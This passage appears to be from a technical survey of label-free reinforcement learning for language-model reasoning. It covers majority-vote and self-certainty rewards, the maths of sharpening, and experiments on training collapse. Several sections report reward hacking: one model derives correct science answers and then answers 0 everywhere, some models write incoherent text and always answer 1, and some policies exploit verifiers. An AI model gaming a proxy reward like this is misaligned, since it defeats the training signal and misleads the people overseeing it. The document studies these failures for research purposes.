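Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer before the update, and $q$ the probability afterwards. The expected reward is $q$, because matching rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The change from $p$ to $q$ costs the least KL divergence if all matching rollouts become more likely by one common factor and all others less likely by another. So the update chooses the $q$ that maximises

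$$q - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so one update raises a share of 0.6 (odds of 1.5) to 0.80 (odds of 4.08). The table continues the sequence for a question with only two possible answers.

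| Idealised updates | Share of the majority answer | Correct share if the majority is right | Correct share if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

As with the Australian capitals, the reward is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated, without giving the rate, that training on the majority vote drives the top answer's probability to 1, and that the result is reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

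The odds keep growing only because each update measures the KL penalty from the policy just before it. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimal share in this example would stay at 0.80 however long training lasted. In practice, the choice of reference policy makes little difference because β is so small. With the β of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues used, the odds multiplier is $e^{1000}$, and a single idealised update would take the share almost to 1. Real updates change the share far less, so the speed of sharpening depends more on the learning rate than on β.

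### What the proof needs

He and colleagues extend this to a whole training run. They prove that if the majority answer to the question never changes and its share rises at every update, the share converges geometrically to 1, so the remaining gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each update. The final policy then gives only the majority answer, and it produces the texts that lead to that answer in the same relative proportions as the original model.

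A rising share isn't enough for the proof in the appendix, because the share could go from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, and never pass 0.8. The proof instead uses the stronger assumption that every real update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance the idealised update would cover. If that fraction is a tenth, the first update takes the share from 0.6 to at least 0.62, whereas the idealised update would take it to 0.80.

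With the stronger assumption, the conclusion does follow. Write $\alpha$ for $e^{1/\beta}$ and $\eta_k$ for the fraction of the distance that update $k$ covers. Then

$$\frac{1-p_{k+1}}{1-p_k} = 1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}$$

Since $p_k$ never falls below its starting value and $\eta_k$ never falls below its minimum, the right-hand side stays below a fixed number less than 1. The gap therefore shrinks geometrically.

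However, the appendix overstates how fast the updates converge, although this error doesn't change what they converge to. For idealised updates with β = 1, its bound implies that each gap is at most 0.37 times the previous one. In the table, the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.197, a ratio of 0.49, and the next two ratios are 0.42 and 0.39. The ratios approach 0.37 from above.

He and colleagues also checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On each problem, the leading answer started with between 7% and 15% of the votes, never lost the lead, and had more than 98% after 50 updates. Its share rose at each of the first ten updates.

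Ordinary training gives less reason to expect a stable majority. A vote among eight rollouts is noisy. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins outright 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. With 64 rollouts, it wins only about 4% of the time. A rising share also doesn't guarantee that an answer keeps its lead. An answer that goes from 15% to 20% loses the lead if another goes from 10% to 30%. The idealised update rules this out by shrinking all the other answers in proportion, but updates for other questions change the same parameters and can shift the answers' shares unevenly.

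*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that records how often each problem's pseudo-label, the majority answer, has changed over recent updates, because the reward is reliable only while the majority answer is correct.

### When the majority changes

If every problem's majority answer stayed fixed, the theorem would also limit accuracy. Suppose a model's most common answer is right for 60 of 100 training problems, while a single sampled answer is right 45% of the time. Sharpening would raise single-answer accuracy from 45% to 60%, but no further. It could drive accuracy to zero on the 40 problems with a wrong majority, but overall accuracy would never fall to zero. So if accuracy on the training problems approaches zero, either the majorities have changed or the policy has stopped giving readable answers.

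Accuracy can also exceed the limit set by the initial majority vote. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote among 64 answers was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After TTRL, single answers were right 83.4% of the time, and a new majority vote reached 85.2%. Unreadable answers may have lowered the first vote's accuracy, but many majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer the explanation that the theorem treats each question separately, whereas a training step adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to one set of parameters. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions.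 By a first-order estimate, the update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

Majority voting works despite wrong labels if the errors they add to the gradients point in unrelated directions. The errors then mostly cancel, while the useful parts of the gradients share a direction and add up. For example, 76 error vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 8.7 if their directions are unrelated, but 76 if they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues compared the expected update from majority voting with the update from the answer key on five models and found no measurable difference in direction.

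They then deliberately introduced errors into the correct labels for one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured the effect as the cosine between the expected updates with and without the errors, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at 1. Flipping the same share by a single rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule made the cosine slightly negative, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

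On the same responses, majority voting had a cosine of 0.997 and Intuitor's self-certainty reward had 0.90. Self-certainty favours confident text on every question, so its errors recur and add up. Picking one rollout at random and rewarding every response that agrees with it had a cosine of 0.96. On average, this rewards each answer according to its frequency, as EMPO does if its clusters contain only identical answers, so a frequency-based reward like EMPO's may point in a slightly worse direction than majority voting.

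The training results support both accounts. Wilson and colleagues looked at 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were used in training. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates with majority voting, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But across all 500 problems, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points, while majority-vote accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with the answer key raised majority-vote accuracy to 84.5%. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from sharpening, and a smaller part came from majority answers that changed from wrong to correct.

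These runs used one model and lasted only 20 updates. Even over nine of those updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions were unrelated, so they had a small component in common. That component could matter over a thousand updates, but these runs were too short to show whether it does.

The limit on accuracy also doesn't apply to problems outside the training set. He et al. held the pseudo-labels fixed for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 small updates from a single batch of rollouts. The majority-voting reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on separate AIME and AMC problems fell to zero. Normal training doesn't reuse one batch nearly this heavily, but the result shows that fixed labels alone don't protect accuracy on other problems.

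### One answer to every question

The most damaging shared error is to give the same answer to everything. If the leading answer has 60% of the votes on average, the average reward is 0.6. A policy that answers 0 to every question gets 1.0. The incentive to do this is strongest on hard questions, where votes are scattered. Switching to a constant answer gains 0.05 if the leading answer has 95% of the votes, and 0.8 if it has 20%.

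Once the policy has reached this state, the reward can no longer change it. All the rollouts agree, so they all earn 1 and every advantage is zero. Only a KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the original model, usually weakly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions with a majority-vote reward. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution with 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. On another, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. In both cases every rollout answers 0, so the wrong answer earns the full reward.

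The model could evidently still do some of the science, even though it would score zero on a test of final answers. This failure differs from Intuitor's empty template, in which the working disappeared as well. The vote depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't reward the policy for either keeping good working or abandoning it.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) was among the first papers to document this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took a new majority vote at every update, whereas earlier methods had usually fine-tuned a model on its majority-voted answers for only one or a few rounds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per update, with 32 rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They used RLOO, an algorithm related to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard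 deviation.

The experiments used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. The trained models were tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the model's accuracy before training. This peak matched the result of training with the answer key for MATH and the older AIME problems, and reached about 75% of that result for DAPO.

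On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the run with the answer key kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 updates, so the policy had seen only around half of the problems when the decline started, and repeated training on the same questions can't be the cause. As accuracy collapsed, the voting reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply. After 1,200 updates the model wrote incoherent text and gave 1 as the answer to every problem. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

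The incoherent text had high entropy, whereas self-certainty training drove entropy close to zero. Low token entropy is therefore not a reliable sign of this kind of hacking, because a policy can produce a completely predictable final answer after almost random text.

Shafayat and colleagues used the original model to take all the votes before training, then kept those labels throughout. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A policy that always answers 1 now earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Freezing the scorer led to hacking in the Intuitor experiments because the frozen model still had to score whatever new text the policy wrote, including padding, which it overrated. A stored list of answers doesn't score new text, so its errors stay confined to particular problems.

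Stored labels also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, but provided far less of the update that the answer key would have given. Their comparison covers early training, when fresh votes are still informative. Over a longer run, the stability of stored labels may well outweigh this drawback.

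The choice of problems also mattered. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, selecting either problems that the model often solved, according to the answer key, or those with the largest majorities among its sampled answers. With either selection, the model completed three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as a model trained with the answer key on all of DAPO. The voting reward quickly settled near 0.9, so the model had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues caution that collapse could still happen with more training.

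## When training on confidence helps and when it collapses

Confidence rewards usually help at first. The improvement lasts from about 20 updates in some self-certainty runs to several hundred with majority voting. The reward, the training problems, the model and the settings could each explain the difference. He et al. varied these one at a time, mostly with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

### Early parity, then collapse

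The main comparison used DAPO's roughly 17,000 competition problems. One run took its rewards from the answer key and the other from the majority vote. Both used 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 40 problems from AMC 2023, an easier competition, with accuracy averaged over 32 answers per problem.

Early in training, the voting reward worked as well as the answer key on all three tests, and at times better. After that, the voting reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

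He and colleagues then looked for settings that would prevent the decline. The table gives their results for majority voting.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per problem | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16; none in one pass with 8 or fewer |
| Mini-batch size | Collapse within 20 steps at size 1; most stable at size 64 |
| KL coefficient of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with more erratic training |
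| Sampling temperature | Unstable labels at 0.6 and 0.8; longer stability but a lower peak at 1.2 |

The first row is surprising, because a vote among 32 rollouts is more reliable than a vote among eight. He et al. suggest that the larger vote also pushes the policy harder towards the majority answer.

The mini-batch size determines how many times the parameters change in each step. After sampling rollouts for 64 problems, the software can make one update from all of them or split them into smaller groups, with one update per group. At size 1, the last of the 64 updates uses votes from the policy as it was 63 updates earlier. He and colleagues attribute the rapid collapse to these stale votes, but the number of updates could explain much of it. Twenty steps at size 1 contain 1,280 updates, more than their most stable run made before it collapsed.

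That run combined all the settings that had helped, but it still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the DAPO dataset. He et al. suggest that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem.

Self-certainty is a partial exception, since it neither collapsed nor improved much in their rollout experiments, whatever the number of rollouts. But a single pass through DAPO, about 266 steps, is probably too short to show that self-certainty is safe. Joarder and colleagues' longest Intuitor runs, on other models, ended at zero accuracy on GSM8K.

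### Small training sets

The number of training problems made a clearer difference than any of these settings. He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while every run with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed and all of those with 512 did.

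The most repetitive training was the safest, so repetition can't be causing the collapse. In 600 steps, the policy sees each problem 600 times when there are 32 problems, about 38 times when there are 512, and only once or twice when there are 16,384.

He and colleagues propose that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the policy memorises answers to particular problems without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These figures are useful for comparing the runs, but they are probably averages per token, because the voting reward on the 32 problems approached 1, and raising the share of one answer from even 60% to 100% requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 over a whole response.

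A simpler explanation may be that small sets are stable because training on them soon stops under GRPO. Once all eight rollouts for a problem give the same answer, that problem no longer affects training. With 32 problems, the policy reached this agreement quickly, so it had almost nothing to learn from for most of the 600 steps. With 512 problems, agreement takes many more updates, so the policy has more time to learn to give every problem the same answer, which also produces agreement.

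Under either explanation, small datasets suit test-time training, in which the model trains on the test questions themselves, as in TTRL. He et al. trained on the 40 AMC 2023 problems, using all 40 in every step, and compared this with training on DAPO at the same batch size. On the AMC problems, the voting reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which was not used in training. The DAPO run rose and fell as before.

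The comparison is only limited evidence that small training sets are safe, because forty competition problems that the model can partly solve are a favourable case. Once training has stopped itself, the same problems yield no further gain. A larger collection would presumably have to be split into small batches, with training restarted from the original model for each one, because carrying one policy from batch to batch is in effect training on a large set.

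### Gains from wrong labels

Training on a small set can help even when its labels are wrong. He et al. sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem from the untrained model, then picked 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, each vote used only eight rollouts, so chance produced one or two correct pseudo-labels at a few early steps. After 100 steps there were none, and the voting reward was converging. The policy was increasingly giving the same wrong answer to each of the 32 problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 went up.

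The model's gains on those tests can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. One possible explanation is Wilson and colleagues' finding that updates from wrong votes can still point in a useful direction. Another is that almost any reward would have improved this model.

He and colleagues also trained on single problems to see what happens to each answer. They chose 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and did a separate 100-step training run on each, with eight rollouts per step and average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the model's preferred answer using *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same output every time.

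The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it was already most likely to give. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-scoring rollout kept switching between right and wrong answers.

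Average accuracy can still rise a lot because, when the greedy answer is already right, sharpening makes sampled answers match it more often.

In a follow-up experiment, they trained on six other problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring rollouts were mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right, but they were the same two that had done so in the first experiment. These two were evidently easy to flip, so they provide little evidence about how often training on one problem fixes another.

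### Which base models last longer

Some models last much longer than others under the same reward. On DAPO with majority voting, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, stayed above 80% throughout. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. A version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, improved at first and collapsed later.

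He et al. extended the comparison to 11 models. Among the Qwen models, the voting reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for those with extra maths training or distilled reasoning, but reached 1.0 by step 180 for the ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions. Every Llama version eventually collapsed. Qwen3 models held up better than Qwen2.5 models, and smaller models held up better than larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and the 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with additional maths training, outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

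They attribute these differences to the *model prior*, meaning how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. This fits the advantage of maths-trained models, whose most common answers are more often right. It fits the effect of size less well, since a larger model from the same family should presumably be right at least as often. He and colleagues suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to noisy rewards. If so, how long a model trains before collapsing depends on more than its prior.

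### The Model Collapse Step as a forecast

If a good prior delays collapse, the time to collapse might indicate which models are worth training with an answer key. Accuracy before training is a poor guide. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the open model OLMo-2. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

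He and colleagues define the *Model Collapse Step* as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% during training with majority voting. This threshold comes very late. Even when the majority answer is wrong, other wrong answers that differ from it are correctly marked wrong, and these "lucky hits" keep reward accuracy high at first. Accuracy can fall below 1% only when wrong answers win nearly every vote and almost no scattered wrong answers remain. The policy is useless by then, but that is acceptable because the run is only meant for comparing models.

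Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those with a later Model Collapse Step improved more on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO with the answer key. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares how often at least one of 256 answers is right with how often a single answer is. The alternative is also unreliable on multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right answer 99% of the time.

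To save computation, He and colleagues sped up the collapse by using a mini-batch size of 1. The seven models then collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps (662 in total), in much the same order as with gentler settings. They estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion (5.6 times as many) for training all seven models with the answer key.

These token counts are estimates that assume 7,000 tokens per response and 32 problems per step. At the paper's default of 64 problems per step, the saving would halve to a factor of 2.8. Most of the saving also comes from the weak models, so the diagnostic would save less on a shortlist of strong candidates. At 32 problems per step, the diagnostic used 448 problems instead of 17,000 for the model that lasted 14 steps, but 6,240 for the model that lasted 195 steps.

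He and colleagues also say that the method needs no correct answers. Training doesn't need them, but measuring reward accuracy and detecting the collapse do. A few hundred labelled problems would probably be enough. A voting reward approaching 1 could also indicate collapse, although a model that was rightly confident would produce the same result.

The sample is only seven models, three of which collapsed by step 22 while the other four lasted at least 112 steps. The difference between these two groups could produce a strong correlation even if the measure didn't rank models correctly within each group. The gain was measured on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The Model Collapse Step looks useful for rejecting bad candidates, but its ability to choose between two good ones needs more testing.

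### Three explanations for the rise and fall

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the same pattern through entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH with three token-level rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy and average log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, they counted right answers in the required format separately from right answers that a grading program would miss.

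| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 right and 261 wrong answers after 40 updates, but its own counts add up to 261 right and 235 wrong. The two totals have probably changed places.)

In the first 20 updates, the number of right answers that the grading program could recognise rose by 28, but the total number of right answers fell by two, so the apparent improvement in maths came entirely from better formatting. By update 40, the model was giving 30 fewer right answers in total than at the start, and its graded score had returned to its starting value.

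*No Free Lunch* describes this as a move from underconfidence to overconfidence. The untrained model hesitates and often fails to give a final answer within the length limit. Lower entropy helps by making it more direct, but further training removes words such as "but" and "wait" that mark a change of approach. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. Half of that drop came in the first 20 updates, when accuracy was generally still rising, so losing such words isn't harmful in itself. If the explanation is right, there must be a point at which too few remain, but the counts don't show where it is.

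To test whether high initial entropy allows a model to improve, the same researchers averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained the blends with self-certainty. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.436 or below barely changed. This may be another effect of format, because instruction tuning lowers entropy and also teaches a model to present its answers properly, which leaves it less to gain from the training.

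He and colleagues object that the base models in their experiments started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions, yet collapsed sooner. The two results can be reconciled because *No Free Lunch* measured how much a model improves early on, while He and colleagues measured how long it takes to collapse. A base model with higher entropy can gain the most in 20 updates and still collapse first.

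Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, offer a geometric explanation. They tracked the entropy of individual tokens during training and grouped the tokens into low entropy (digits and symbols), medium entropy (words such as "let" and "therefore") and high entropy (words such as "perhaps" and "suppose"). The average entropies of the three groups give a point in three-dimensional space, and the points from a training run form a cloud whose volume can be calculated.

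Successful runs stayed within a compact region. In one failed run on Qwen3-8B, where the reward increased with every extra token, the volume shrank to 0.006. In another, on the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it grew to 8.125. Zhang, Cheng and Chu conclude that a capable base model keeps the policy within bounds, though they note that the geometry is a metaphor they have not formalised.

The volumes are more useful for describing the failures than for explaining them. All the label-free runs eventually collapsed, including the ones classed as successful. The cloud for a successful run stops at peak validation accuracy, whereas the cloud for a failed run continues until accuracy reaches zero, so the comparison includes the collapse only for failed runs. It does show that entropy can rise too far as well as fall too far, which is hard to explain with an account based only on entropy falling.

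In all three explanations, the starting model matters and early improvement doesn't predict lasting improvement. They differ on which property of the model is decisive. Zhang, Cheng and Chu point to reasoning ability, *No Free Lunch* to initial entropy and knowledge of the subject, and He and colleagues to whether confident answers tend to be right. Maths-trained models should do well under all three explanations, so their results can't show which one is right. *No Free Lunch* reports that Qwen2.5-Math, for example, kept improving throughout training.

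A better test would use a model that is confident, articulate and systematically wrong about one subject. If correctness is what matters, training on that subject should do harm from the start, even if the model reasons well in general. The closest experiment so far is the one with 32 wrong labels, where accuracy on other problems rose, but that set was so small that the result may not carry over to ordinary training.

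### How much of the gain comes from the reward

If the early gain comes mostly from format, a reward that ignores confidence might produce it too. Zhang, Cheng and Chu tested one that only penalised long responses. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across six maths tests, with responses limited to 4,000 tokens.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
| Answer key | 62.6% |
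| Length penalty | 63.1% |
| Summed entropy | 60.7% |
| Averaged entropy | 55.7% |

The length penalty contains no information about correctness or confidence, yet it did as well as a reward based on the answer key. Averaged entropy, the only label-free reward in the table with no built-in preference for short responses, did worst. The 4,000-token limit probably explains much of this, because Qwen3-8B in thinking mode often reaches the limit before it answers. Without any training, doubling the limit raised its chance of solving a MATH-500 problem at least once in five attempts from 80.5% to 91.9%. With the higher limit, a different entropy-based reward did better than the length penalty.

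These scores also overstate how well every label-free reward works. Zhang, Cheng and Chu stopped each run at its peak accuracy on a validation set, and finding that peak requires correct answers.

As a more extreme control, Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. They reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math could still improve, though other model families benefited less reliably. Some researchers suspected that Qwen models had seen the test problems before. Mao and colleagues describe a later study that found evidence of this in Qwen2.5. In that study, only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Other researchers suggested that GRPO's clipping rule might explain the gains from random rewards by favouring outputs to which the model already assigns high probability.

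Mao and colleagues re-examined the question using OLMo-2, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. They used synthetic arithmetic word problems, which make it less likely that the model has memorized the answers. They trained for 500 steps, randomly giving each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

At the end of the main stage of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, while training with random rewards added 4.3. After the first 5 billion tokens of a second stage, which used more curated text, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

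The effect was unreliable even within that second stage. Across 12 checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. This is roughly what one would expect, because a random reward is as likely to encourage any given response as to discourage it. A single run can drift a long way, but the reward doesn't steer it towards better answers. When the model can already do the arithmetic but rarely does so, some of these drifts happen to make it do so more often.

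Two further experiments support that reading. In one, Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints from before and after the stage change on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the training data was identical, the difference must come from the models.

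The other experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In at least some runs, the instruction was enough to produce the right kind of behaviour even without a problem to solve.

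Given these results, a rise in accuracy after 20 or 50 updates is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from its own confidence. Confidence rewards may still be better than random ones. Mao and colleagues did not compare the two, and Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made Qwen2.5 much worse while self-certainty improved it. A convincing experiment would also train the same model separately with a random reward, a length penalty and a reward for correct format, and would report the average of several runs for each. Most papers on confidence rewards lack this set of controls.

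### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable when training goes beyond what the model knows. Their evidence is strongest for ordinary base models on large training sets and weaker for maths-trained models, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had not collapsed when its run ended and *No Free Lunch* reported no decline in Qwen2.5-Math. The sharpening theorem doesn't prove that collapse is inevitable, because it predicts that the model will grow more certain of its initial majority answer to each problem, not that it will give the same answer to every problem.

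Two groups have proposed fixes. Lu and colleagues argue for using internal feedback selectively, because rescaling self-certainty doesn't correct its ranking of the answers. Joarder and colleagues combine self-certainty with agreement among answers.

Combining the self-certainty and agreement rewards makes sense because they fail differently. An empty template can earn high self-certainty, but it has no final answer, so it earns no agreement reward. A policy that writes incoherent text and then always answers 1 earns full agreement but low self-certainty. Combining the rewards reduces the reward for both strategies, but a policy that writes a short, predictable text and always ends it with the same answer would still score well on both measures.

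The length of the experiments matters. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the Qwen model failed under Intuitor within about 7,400 problems. Joarder and colleagues ran Intuitor on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for up to about 43,000 problems. The most stable voting run that He and colleagues report collapsed after about 64,000 problems. A fix that lasts as long as Intuitor took to fail is a real improvement on Intuitor, but it doesn't show whether the fix prevents collapse or only delays it.

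In practice, delaying the collapse for a long time might be enough. If accuracy stays near its peak for several hundred updates instead of 20, the stopping point can be much less precise. But the proxy reward doesn't show when accuracy peaks, so someone has to choose a stopping point in advance or check progress against a few correct answers.

### A model that checks its own answers

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking answers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 34, one solution is 4 × 7 + 6. If each number appears once and the four basic operations are allowed, three numbers can be arranged into 192 expressions and four numbers into 7,680. Checking a proposed expression takes only a few operations.

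They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In the self-verification runs, the model proposed an expression, then had to answer "True" or "False" when a second prompt asked whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. The comparison runs used average log-probability and a correct-answer reward.

For self-verification, the training reward must have been the model's own verdict, with a program used to measure true accuracy and to reward the correct-answer run. The paper's wording is ambiguous, since it states that a ground-truth scoring function was used "for reward score computation", which could mean that the program supplied the reward in every run. In that case, reward accuracy under self-verification would have been 100% throughout, and the run would have been the same as the correct-answer run. Instead,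 reward accuracy varied, and the paper describes the self-verification reward as a proxy.

Self-verification clearly outperformed average log-probability on both models. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the verifier, then recovered and stayed above 50%. True accuracy kept rising. They take the recovery as a sign that the method resists reward hacking.

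The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that always replied "True" would have a reward accuracy equal to the share of correct expressions, which rises as the policy improves. The continued rise in true accuracy is more persuasive. A verifier that always gives the same verdict provides no training signal, so at least some of the verdicts must have separated good expressions from bad ones.

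The checking also depended on how capable the model was and how the prompt was worded. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved only with the stricter of two verification prompts, which told the model not to search for its own solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability doesn't change as the policy improves. But in this experiment a language model did the checking, and it could make mistakes that the policy might learn to exploit. In addition, a short program can check every Countdown answer perfectly. The method would be most valuable for tasks where no such program exists, and there the model's verdicts are likely to be less accurate and harder to audit.

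## Searching for the labels a model finds most coherent

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm from 2025, labels a whole set of claims true or false together, without an answer key, whereas the Countdown verifier judged one answer at a time. ICM searches for the set of labels in which a pretrained model can best predict each label from all the others. Those labels then train a reward model, which trains an assistant. In ICM, the label on one claim is evidence about the rest, unlike in majority voting, which produces pseudo-labels for each question separately.

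### The score

Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. *Mutual predictability* is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label when its prompt contains the claim and all the other labelled claims:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \ln P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The other claims serve as examples in the prompt. If their labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, the model can continue the pattern, so it assigns each label a high probability.

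The trouble is that a set of labels that are all "true" is also easy to predict. The designer therefore supplies simple rules of *logical consistency*. For example, two solutions to a maths problem with different final answers can't both be right. The full score subtracts the number of contradictions $I(D)$, with a constant α to set the balance:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

Take four claims:

1. Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia.
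2. Sydney, not Canberra, is the capital of Australia.
3. Ottawa is the capital of Canada.
4. Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

The designer's rule is that exactly one of the first two is true. The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 1.

| Labels | Pattern | Probability of each label | $P(D)$ | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T, T | Everything is true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 1 | −1.42 |
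| T, F, T, F | The city is the capital | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| F, T, F, T | The city is the country's largest | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| T, F, F, T | None | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |

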